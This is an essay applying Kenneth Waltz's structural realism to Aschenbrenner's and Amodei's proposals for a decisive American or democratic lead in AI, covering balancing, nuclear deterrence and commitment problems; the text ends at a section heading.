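# Realist Objections to Seeking Decisive AI Superiority

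## Waltz's argument and the idea of decisive AI superiority

Decisive AI superiority is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for a state to dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. No state has such a lead, and specialists disagree about whether any could get one. Since 2024, several American writers, AI company leaders and officials have urged the United States to seek one, alone or with other democracies. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that whoever holds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) will have complete dominance over whoever does not. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead and use it to set terms for the rest of the world.

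Structural realism is a theory of international politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz published in 1979. In this theory, the lack of any authority above states and the distribution of power among them shape how states behave. Waltz later used it to consider what happens when one state becomes far stronger than all the others, a question that proposals for decisive AI superiority also raise. He expected such a state to use its power badly and the others to resist it. He was writing about the United States after the Cold War, and he died in 2013, before any of the proposals existed. Some of his argument applies easily to AI, but some may not apply at all.

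### Anarchy, self-help and balancing

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. A shopkeeper who is robbed can call the police, but when a country is invaded, the United Nations cannot make the invader leave. *Reckless States and Realism* (John Mearsheimer, 2009), a critique of Waltz by another leading realist, reduces his starting points to two, that states live in anarchy and that their first goal is to survive. It follows that every state has to provide for its own security, which Waltz calls self-help, and that every state will care how its strength compares with that of others.

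That comparison changes over time. Europe before 1945 had several great powers (a multipolar system), the Cold War had two (bipolar), and the Soviet collapse left only the United States (unipolar). When one state pulls ahead, others can balance against it by building up their own forces and economies (internal balancing) or by joining with other states (external balancing). A weaker state can also bandwagon, siding with the stronger one in the hope of sharing its gains. Waltz thinks this is unwise, because the stronger state takes most of the gains and becomes more dangerous.

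Structural realists disagree about how much power is enough. Waltz, a defensive realist, holds that a state that seeks too much power provokes resistance and ends up less safe, while Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, holds that states are safest when they dominate. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Glenn Snyder (2002) explains that for a defensive realist, each extra increment of power adds less security than the last, until seeking more is no longer worthwhile. Mearsheimer sees no such decline short of hegemony, the position of being the only great power in a system. *The Best Defense*, in The National Interest, explains that defensive realists expect states to stop well short of hegemony when geography, technology or social organization favours the defender. A technology that strongly favoured the attacker would therefore weaken Waltz's case against seeking too much power, and some analysts think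 AI is such a technology.

Both schools rely on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. Snyder points out that, strictly speaking, the dilemma arises between states that want only to keep what they have but cannot be sure of each other's intentions. If a state really is seeking to dominate, its rivals have read it correctly, and there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Better communication might therefore calm China if it wrongly suspected the United States of seeking AI supremacy, but could do much less if American leaders had announced that goal.

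### Why Waltz expected unipolarity to fail

Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), calls unipolarity the least durable arrangement that international politics can have, and gives two reasons.

One is overextension, in which a dominant power takes on too many tasks beyond its borders and weakens itself in the long run, even if no rival acts against it. He cites the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who examined 336 polities and concluded that imperial decay comes mainly from the misuse of power, which follows inevitably from its concentration.

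The other reason, Waltz argues, is that weaker states will fear what the leader may do later, even if it now acts with "moderation, restraint, and forbearance". He compares this to the reasoning of the American founders, who warned against power without checks and balances, and asks why unbalanced power should be any less dangerous between countries than inside one. The founders designed the separation of powers to constrain whoever might become president, whatever their character. No court or legislature restrains states in this way, so the only check on a great power is another power strong enough to resist it. Power is unbalanced, in this sense, when no other state or coalition can check it.

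Waltz then describes how a powerful state with decent intentions comes to behave in ways that frighten others. For almost half a century, the Soviet threat kept American policy steady. Western Europe and Japan could mostly count on American protection because protecting them served American security. After the threat vanished, Colin Powell, then the country's top military officer, remarked that he was running out of enemies: "I'm down to Castro and Kim Il Sung." A state without such a threat can act or not as it likes, and whatever is happening at home decides which it does. As Waltz puts it, "absence of threat permits policy to become capricious." By capricious he means sporadic and self-willed, not malicious.

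Waltz's example is Bosnia. As Yugoslavia broke up, the United States did not respond to genocidal war there until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. Waltz says that Washington then acted to preserve its leadership in Europe, and that its own security had little to do with it. This one example is not quite enough to make his case, though he thinks it is. Bosnia shows that domestic politics set the timing of American policy, but the intervention also helped to end the war, so a capricious act can be a good one. Still, other states could not have predicted it or relied on it.

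Waltz doubts that a democracy would be an exception. He accepts that democracies rarely fight each other, but adds that "the internal excellence of states is a brittle basis of peace." Democracies fight their share of wars against other kinds of state, sometimes to make them democratic, and they do not always spare one another. The United States undermined Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, because its leaders thought his government was taking a wrong turn. Allende fell during the Cold War, when the United States still faced the Soviet Union but had no counterweight in its own hemisphere. The case is therefore evidence about unchecked local power more than about the absence of enemies.

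Waltz ends by warning that trying to keep a dominant position is "the surest way to undermine it". He wrote that the United States was pushing Russia and China together, despite their long border and history of conflict, by expanding NATO eastward and lecturing China's leaders on how to rule their country. The two governments have since drawn much closer, as he warned, though NATO expansion was hardly the only cause.

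### What the theory leaves open

Waltz claims less than this pessimism might suggest. He says that a new balance will form but that the timing cannot be predicted from theory. His theory describes the pressures that the international system puts on states, and explaining how a particular government responds requires a separate theory of foreign policy. He also does not expect states always, or even usually, to balance. Some appease or bandwagon, and some are too weak or divided to do anything else. He attributes the slow reaction to American primacy in the 1990s to a lack of other great powers that could form a balance, since the Cold War left only one standing while earlier great wars had left several.

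This modesty makes the theory hard to refute, because a balance that has not formed may still form later. Waltz's specific forecasts are easier to check. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, a 1993 article, he named three candidates for great-power rank: Japan, China, and Germany or a West European state. Only China became a great power. Japan, which he thought would not renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely, still had none a quarter of a century later, and Europe never acquired the common foreign and military policy it would have needed. One out of three is a weak record for predicting which states will balance, though China's rise was enough to end the United States' time as the only great power. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* likewise describes the present distribution of AI power as bipolar, between the United States and China.

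Mearsheimer sees a deeper weakness in Waltz's theory, which does not assume that states are rational. Waltz relies instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to prosper and states that ignore them tend to suffer. Mearsheimer replies that international outcomes result from what great powers do, and that a theory that lets them behave foolishly much of the time cannot count on them to balance. The great powers let Prussia win three wars between 1862 and 1870. They failed to stop Hitler in the 1930s, and if he had not invaded the Soviet Union he might have kept most of Europe. Mearsheimer also borrows from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera three cases in which no effective coalition formed and one state achieved hegemony: Rome, the Ch'in dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the Western Hemisphere.

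Mearsheimer uses Waltz's premise to argue for seeking superiority. If some rivals may be reckless, deterrence is less reliable and allies may not help, so a sensible state should want to be much stronger than it would need to be if all its rivals were calculating. He applies this to China, and says that in Waltz's world it makes good sense for the United States to run risks to keep its lead. This is the best realist case for an American advantage in AI, but Mearsheimer concedes that on Waltz's theory seeking outright hegemony would still be self-defeating. He also expects the reckless state to feel more threatened by such policies and to respond more aggressively. His argument supports wanting a margin over China, but not decisive superiority.

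### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world ..." (quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may also need to be safe from existing and future attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition, in which the holder can get its way by every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. Mearsheimer considered a similar advantage before AI entered the discussion. Snyder reports that Mearsheimer, in his 2001 book, thought global hegemony virtually impossible except for a state that could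 devastate its rivals "without fear of retaliation".

Why would AI produce such a thing? Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collect the arguments under the name "dominance doctrine". The reasoning runs in stages:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so that progress no longer waits on human researchers. The best system then also improves fastest, and a small lead widens until nobody can close it.
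2. The leader turns this capacity to military ends. The possibilities include new biological weapons, huge coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undo mutual assured destruction.
3. The leader can now neutralize its opponents cheaply, by attack or by threat, and can forcibly stop every other AI programme.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the end state a "strategic monopoly" on power and compares its holder to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

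Each stage is open to doubt, and the last looks hardest. Waltz's discussion of Chinese missiles shows why. In 2000 China had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. These missiles were vulnerable and slow to fuel, yet Waltz still asked whether any president would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego when a few missiles might have gone uncounted. A first strike has to succeed almost completely, and its planners have to be confident beforehand that it will. Patell and Guest make the same point in general terms and conclude that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces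 in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other specialists expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether advanced AI would alter the nuclear balance at all, or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

Mateusz adds that the United States was vastly stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the political result it wanted. That is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to use AI to spread democracy, but it is less relevant to disarming a rival, which is a narrower task than remaking one. A superintelligence might also find methods nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues liken humans speculating about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason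 for low confidence in either direction, but it is no reason to plan on success.

### Two objections, and how to test them

Two objections to seeking decisive AI superiority follow from Waltz's article. First, a state without external checks tends to act arbitrarily and expand its aims, however good its intentions. Second, other states, fearing what the leading state may become, will resist in ways that can defeat the strategy.

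Rivals' alarm matters most while a state is still gaining power, and the state's conduct becomes the main concern once rivals can no longer respond. American power in the Western Hemisphere was so great that Waltz uses the region both as evidence that unchecked states show little self-restraint and as an example of weak states unable to combine. If AI conferred a decisive advantage, the whole world might come to resemble that region. Rendall and colleagues write that such an advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", and Waltz himself says that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it contemplated have changed. In that case, his forecast that balances return would no longer hold. The worry about conduct would remain, because the founders' warning was already about power inside a hierarchy.

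AI might also remove the limit that Waltz thought overextension places on dominant states. He expected that staying dominant would take more economic, military and demographic resources than America had. A state with automated industry and soldiers might never run short, so its aims could keep expanding without the exhaustion that used to bring empires down. This would make the strategy more durable, but it would be bad for everyone subject to it.

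The alarm objection applies whether or not decisive superiority is possible, because foreign governments need only fear it to resist. If it proves impossible, the United States will have provoked that resistance and gained nothing. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why assurances may not help. The "power shift" problem is that a state's good behaviour under today's constraints tells a rival little about how it will behave without them. The "type shift" problem is that a state's intentions change with its personnel or its opportunities, so even a sincere promise may not last. Together, these problems restate Waltz's point about moderation and give reasons for it. Patell and Guest also think that real rivals will be unsure whether an American advantage is coming or would last, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent the worst reactions.

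The conduct objection would gain support if the leader's goals grew with its lead, or if its policy shifted in ways that no change in outside danger explained, especially if the shifts followed elections, personal quarrels or commercial interests. It would lose support if the leader gave up gains it could easily take, or bound itself to rules and kept them when they worked against its interests. A response to a real threat is not evidence either way, however harsh it is. Congress, courts and elections sometimes restrain American power, as advocates can point out, but in Waltz's account of Bosnia, domestic politics made policy capricious.

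The alarm objection makes two claims, that rivals resist because of the leader's bid and that their resistance can defeat it. The best evidence for the first would be new spending, new coalitions or sabotage that follow the leader's moves, hurt the states undertaking them, and are explained by their governments as responses to those moves. The main alternative, which supporters of an AI race often assert, is that China would race whatever the United States did. Evidence that a rival was already making the same effort before the bid, or sided with the leader after it, would count against the objection. The second claim can fail even where the first holds, since alarmed states may resist and lose. Waltz's theory doesn't predict when a new balance will form, and this gap matters most for the second claim. Waltz thought that a new balance, slow as it might seem to people living through it, would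 come "in the blink of an eye" by historical standards. But a balance that forms a generation later would not stop a leader who needs only a few years of advantage to make it permanent.

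## Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead in superintelligence

Aschenbrenner argues for an American lead of roughly a few years in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, the book-length manuscript he released on 4 June 2024. Lawfare reported that the manuscript forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people do, as soon as 2027, and that he was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis. His financial interest is a reason to read the forecast with care, but the strategic argument has to be judged separately. The chapter is one of the fullest published cases for decisive superiority, though Aschenbrenner acknowledges some problems that weaken his argument.

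### How the plan would work

Aschenbrenner begins by arguing that superintelligence, which he imagines as billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

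Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner also has to explain how the United States could overcome China's. He argues that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A lead of a couple of years would let the winner destroy a rival's forces without suffering heavy losses. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

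Aschenbrenner thinks a short lead would be enough for the United States to win, but he wants a two-year lead so that it can win safely. With only two months, he expects the country to race through the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, with no chance to slow down. With two years, it could use part of the lead to pause for six months at a critical point, or give much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

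He does not think the longer lead will come by itself. In 2024 he pointed out that China could already make 7-nanometre chips, good enough for AI, and that in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He thought it could steal whatever else it needed because security at American labs was so poor. He therefore wanted the labs locked down, the largest data centres built in America, and the companies working with the intelligence agencies and the military.

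The last step is a deal with China, offered only once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on the spread of dangerous systems. Aschenbrenner thinks Beijing would agree because it would have no other option. He wants the offer made partly to prevent a desperate Chinese attempt at sabotage, and he concedes that incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" during the approach to superiority.

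### What would hold the winner to its offer

China would abandon its own pursuit of superintelligence, falling further behind with every month of compliance, in exchange for an American promise to behave well afterwards. The United States could punish China for cheating, but China could do nothing if the United States broke its promise, because a lead that left China able to retaliate would not be decisive.

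This is a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a fight and still fail to reach one, because one of them will later have the power to break it and perhaps a motive to do so. If nobody can punish a state for breaking a promise, the promise lasts only as long as the state wants to keep it. Waltz thought that an unthreatened state's policy becomes capricious because it follows the state's moods. Every later president would have to honor the guarantee, including any who had opposed it.

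Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning when he dismisses treaties. In a note on arms control, he points out that American and Soviet negotiators in the 1980s left each side thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. Disarmament to very low levels is unstable, he says, because one crash programme could overturn it, and he thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. But his own offer would be even less stable, because it would leave one party permanently able to break the agreement with almost no penalty.

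Good intentions would not make the guarantee safe either, and might make it less so. To show why China must not win, Aschenbrenner lists the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong and the threat to Taiwan. The United States would have promised not to interfere in such things even though it could stop them easily and without risk. Many Americans would find that promise shameful, and a president might break it for admirable reasons. Chinese leaders can read the same list, so they have little reason to expect that the United States would leave them in power.

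*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, analyzes whether states could deter one another from building superintelligence. It sets out a related premise, that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had the technology. The paper defines such disempowerment as the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's great-power status. If Chinese leaders expect this, a guarantee of non-interference will not reassure them much.

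The political scientist Davide Fiammenghi describes the same problem as a repeated game in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011). He considers a rising power that gives its rivals benefits so that they will not combine against it. This arrangement can last if steady cooperation is worth more to the rising power than one round of cheating followed by lasting hostility. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation is worth 3 a year, while cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that because the rivals turn hostile. Cheating gains the rising power 2 in the first year but loses it 2 in every later year, so a state that cares enough about its future will keep its word. If the rivals become too weak to retaliate, however, cheating brings 5 every year, and even a very patient state does better by cheating.

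Fiammenghi adds that rivals can anticipate this. They should grow more worried as the leader nears the point at which it no longer needs them, and once they conclude that it has tricked them, they will turn on it. The leader will then lose the goodwill its generosity had won. By this logic, the United States would share benefits generously under Aschenbrenner's plan while it still had something to fear, and would share less afterwards.

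Aschenbrenner's precedent for the deal is the nuclear one, in which the United States offered help with peaceful atomic energy in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. That bargain worked fairly well. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and had helped draft the text, so the United States made its promises while a rival could check its power. The years when only America had the bomb are a better comparison, and America did not turn that lead into dominance.

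China might sign without trusting the American offer, since refusing could be worse. That is plausible, and weak states have often accepted bad terms. But signing would amount to surrender, and a government that foresees this may prefer a dangerous gamble while it still has the means. Rendall and colleagues also mention the possibility that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. Perhaps an automated system could enforce a treaty against both parties. Nobody has built one, and it would have to be in place before the lead became decisive, in a form the leading country could not remove.

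The third is to rely on the American constitution. Aschenbrenner says it will be hard for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to use such power, and hopes the United States will follow the "wisdom of the Framers" and let different values flourish. But the Framers did not trust the wisdom of whoever held power, which is Waltz's point. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner describes how a foreign dictator could rule permanently through robotic police who never disobey, and nothing in the technology he describes would stop an American president from doing the same.

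### A lead too large to balance

The strongest reply to Waltz is that he underrated how much power a state can have. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful. The gap between the United States and everyone else was unusually wide, and two oceans separated it from the other great powers, so it seemed less menacing to them than an equally strong neighbour would have. Earlier coalitions had formed against land powers surrounded by their rivals, such as Napoleon's France. Coalitions are also hard to organize, since each member would like the others to bear the burden. When the leader is far enough ahead, states that might have resisted it accept its leadership instead.

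Fiammenghi tries to combine this argument with Waltz's in a single curve that relates a state's power, relative to other states, to its security, meaning its chance of survival. The curve rises at first because a weak state that grows stronger attracts allies and deters enemies, who find it too much trouble to combine against it. It keeps rising until the state holds about a third of the military capabilities in the system, a figure he takes from Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of European great powers since 1495.

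Beyond that point, security falls. Allies gain little from further protection and begin to resent the control that comes with it, so some leave. Neutral states realize that they may soon have to submit to the winner, so they join the other side. Germany was much stronger in 1905 than in 1887 but less safe, because Bismarck's alliances had protected it in 1887, and by 1905 France, Russia and Britain were increasingly opposed to it. The number of states that resist matters little. Most of Europe's small states sided with Napoleon, but Britain, Russia and Austria still made his position precarious.

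Fiammenghi thinks the curve turns up again at about 45 per cent of all capabilities. In theory a state would need more than half to be safe from a coalition of everyone else, but as Wohlforth pointed out, coalitions always waste some effort, so a little less is enough. Rivals then stop resisting because resistance is useless. Macedon and Rome reached this stage. The thresholds are rough, and Fiammenghi concedes that the first may look arbitrary, but the shape of the curve matters more than the figures. It implies that a state which has passed the first threshold can reasonably either stop there or try to reach the second.

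Aschenbrenner's plan would require the United States to survive the dip, the period after other states conclude that it is about to pull away and before it can disarm them. Its allies may drift off, and neutral states may line up with China. Rivals who expect to lose everything may attack or sabotage its data centres. Nuclear-armed rivals could also do more damage than Napoleon's enemies, who could threaten his armies and his throne but could not destroy Paris in half an hour.

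The best answer to this objection is that an intelligence explosion lasting months would be faster than any rise in history, and Fiammenghi allows that balancing fails if the leader rises too fast for others to organize. Sarah Kreps, in the volume from Perry World House and RAND, argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. If so, getting through that period quickly is safer for everyone. But Aschenbrenner wants a long lead so that the United States can slow down. The six-month pause he suggests would make an AI accident less likely but increase the danger from China, because it would come in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when rivals would have the clearest warning and the strongest reason to act.

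Fiammenghi believed that the United States had already passed the upper threshold by 2011, but it got there when the Soviet Union collapsed after decades of balancing against it, not by pushing through the dip in security. This shows that a state can be too strong to balance, but it provides little evidence about whether a state can reach that position while a capable rival is watching.

The position also did not last. Fiammenghi concentrates on alliances and treats internal balancing, a rival's own growth, as relatively ineffective. China did not form a grand coalition against the United States, but it built up its own strength until the two countries led the world in AI. Supporters of the plan can answer that AI is different because a lead in it would compound, so a rival could never catch up through its own growth. That could be true, but it is a claim about technology, and neither Wohlforth's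 argument nor Fiammenghi's curve supports it.

Offensive realists would draw a bolder conclusion, since superintelligence might create the one kind of state that Mearsheimer thinks could achieve global hegemony, a state that need not fear retaliation. Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 chapter on AI and global hegemony applies offensive realism to this prospect, and Rendall and colleagues cite him among the writers who argue that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. But offensive realism applies equally to every great power. If Washington should seek superiority at some risk, Beijing should do the same, or at least run great risks to stop Washington.

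These arguments concern only the second objection, that resistance will defeat the strategy, and not the first, about how an unchecked state behaves. Fiammenghi's curve measures the leader's own chance of survival, not anyone else's safety. *Unrest Assured*, a later article disputing that unipolarity is peaceful, interprets Wohlforth's claim of stability as covering both durability and peace. Even if he is right about both, a durable and peaceful order can still treat the countries under it arbitrarily.

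The reply makes the first objection more serious, because it succeeds only if nobody can check the leader. Wohlforth thought the main threat to the American order was that the United States might fail to stay involved in the world. He meant this as a warning to his own country, but it is also an admission that everyone else's security would depend on American domestic politics, which was what troubled Waltz about Bosnia.

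### Nuclear weapons and political control

Decisive superiority may be unattainable. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay for Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon argues that AGI will leave the great powers as vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons as they are now. He worries more about the spread of weapons of mass destruction and damage to social cohesion. Like other sceptics, he also points out that a brilliant design still has to get through procurement and production.

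Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that no rational government would attempt a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, they are easier to launch than to stop, and even one getting through would be intolerable. But Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will reverse the first two conditions, so Weisiger's conclusion depends on the point in dispute.

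The third condition is harder to reverse. As evidence that defences can work, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which the defenders intercepted. That was a success against conventional warheads, but the three missiles that got through could have destroyed three cities if they had been nuclear. A country that expected an attack on its arsenal would also prepare for it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might in some respects make nuclear forces easier to protect, and that weaker states might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, in which case killing their leaders would not prevent retaliation.

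A successful disarming strike looks unlikely, but Fearon's doubts about superintelligence do not rule it out. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine but were still dangerous. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, also allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems.

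LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, argues that the race to AGI is a bad bet. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if it undermines deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins. The first claim seems right. Aschenbrenner could accept the second and still say that the danger would be worse if China led.

Below the nuclear level, Weisiger expects AGI to bring real but limited gains. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's 1940 invasion of France was a gamble that could have ended in disaster if French and British generals had reacted faster. A superior mind might have made the same gamble, but it could not have removed the risk. In Ukraine, each side soon counters the other's new drones with jamming or netting, and an innovation's value depends on the pace of resupply.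 These are good reasons to doubt that the first human-level systems would win wars outright. They apply less well to Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the systems are far beyond human level and robot factories have solved the supply problem.

Weisiger doubts that victory would bring political control, citing Afghanistan and Iraq as Mateusz does. He expects AI to make occupation harder in one respect, because people who suspect that every friendly message is AI-generated propaganda may become more loyal to their own side. He also thinks that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not win everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's own example of the 1991 Gulf War supports Weisiger's doubt, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after the coalition crushed Iraq's army.

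Aschenbrenner could answer that he wants only to stop China and everyone else from building dangerous AI. That is a smaller aim than governing them, but it would apply to every country and have no end date. If automated soldiers never tire, a permanent machine occupation could keep control where occupations used to fail, which would be a disaster by the standard of the first objection.

### Whether a realist should expect the order to last

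Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism". One criticism of it is that realists expect rivalry to return and security to be temporary, whereas Aschenbrenner expects this to hold only until America wins the race. Even in the 1990s, when its relative power was at its peak, the United States withdrew from Somalia, did little about Russia's war in Chechnya, and failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. A leading state frustrated in this way may decide that it needs a still larger lead and rely more and more on force, where its advantage is greatest.

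Whether the criticism succeeds depends on how sudden the jump to superintelligence is. If a system slightly behind the best can still protect a country's forces or do terrible damage, rivals remain dangerous and the lead is temporary. If the jump opens a wide gap, the winner might use it to shut down every other programme, ending the anarchy that realists describe. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the second case. Even then, Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The winner would have to keep watching the whole world through successive administrations, with no rival to keep its policy steady.

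## Amodei's coalition of democracies

Aschenbrenner's plan ends with one country promising to use overwhelming power well. Amodei would give the lead to a group of democracies. Elections, courts and partners might then restrain a leading power after its rivals no longer can, though Waltz doubted this. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would build the technology, and the chip controls he wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests are a reason to read him carefully, but they do not settle whether he is right.

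### The entente strategy of 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a long essay mostly about medicine and economic growth, gives the strategy only a few paragraphs. He expects AI to improve health almost as a matter of course, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalize China, and it did not. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning systems that are more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

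The coalition would gain its lead by securing the supply chain for AI, building larger systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The lead would give it a stick, "robust military superiority", and a carrot, a share in the benefits of AI for any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a superior enemy. Amodei thinks even a temporary lead might start this process, and that the democracies could perhaps make their lead durable. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991".

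American unipolarity began that year, so Amodei hopes to make permanent the very arrangement that Waltz expected to fail.

Amodei compares the carrot, an offer to share AI's benefits, to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the Eisenhower administration shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The precedent is not very encouraging. The Soviet Union kept competing and exported its own reactors, and, as the commentator Richard D. North (2025) points out, the nuclear stand-off outlived the programme. Sharing benefits can also spread the capability that the sharer wanted to control. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

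The strategy also aims to change autocracies from within. Amodei wants democracies to win the "information war" by offering channels of information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Aschenbrenner would at least promise not to interfere in China's affairs, whereas Amodei in 2024 came close to promising the opposite. Many people would welcome the fall of a repressive government, but Chinese leaders could read, without having to guess, that the coalition hoped to use its lead to help their citizens remove them.

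### What Amodei kept and changed in 2026

By January 2026, Amodei was also worried about democracies. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and ahead of AI companies. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own people. Because AI tools need so few people to run them, a government might use them to get around these safeguards, some of which Amodei says are already eroding.

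Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice harder to judge, because both have legitimate uses in defence. His main fear is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems.

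These limits mostly apply to what democracies do at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate when democracies use them against autocracies, and that he wants their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" those governments from the inside. It also mentions Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million. Amodei proposes one limit on conduct abroad, an international taboo under which some offensive uses of autonomous weapons would count as crimes against humanity, but he does not say who would enforce it against a victorious coalition.

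Amodei kept the rest of the strategy. He still considers denying chips to China perhaps the most important single step, and still wants the democracies to be militarily superior to the autocracies.

Amodei describes the coalition most fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend one another, and spread AI's economic benefits within the group, for example by harmonizing the approval of new medicines. In 2024 he wanted members to support a strategy of promoting democracy. Now they would have to meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression and having safeguards against it. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies, then admit countries that are less naturally aligned, and ideally the whole world. The coalition would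 contain and compete with regimes that stay committed to repression. This is milder than his earlier aim of helping dissidents topple them, which he has not withdrawn.

Amodei's position changed most on the pace of AI development. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He allowed only a slight moderation, in which chip controls would hold China back for a few years and the democracies could use part of that time to build AI more carefully. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a two-year lead. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these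 without waiting for others.

Coordination among companies in democracies fits Amodei's January position, since he already wanted common rules for them. Global cooperation fits less well, because it makes sense only if autocracies might agree to some restraint, and in January he could not see how anyone would persuade them.

### The liberal case for a democratic leader

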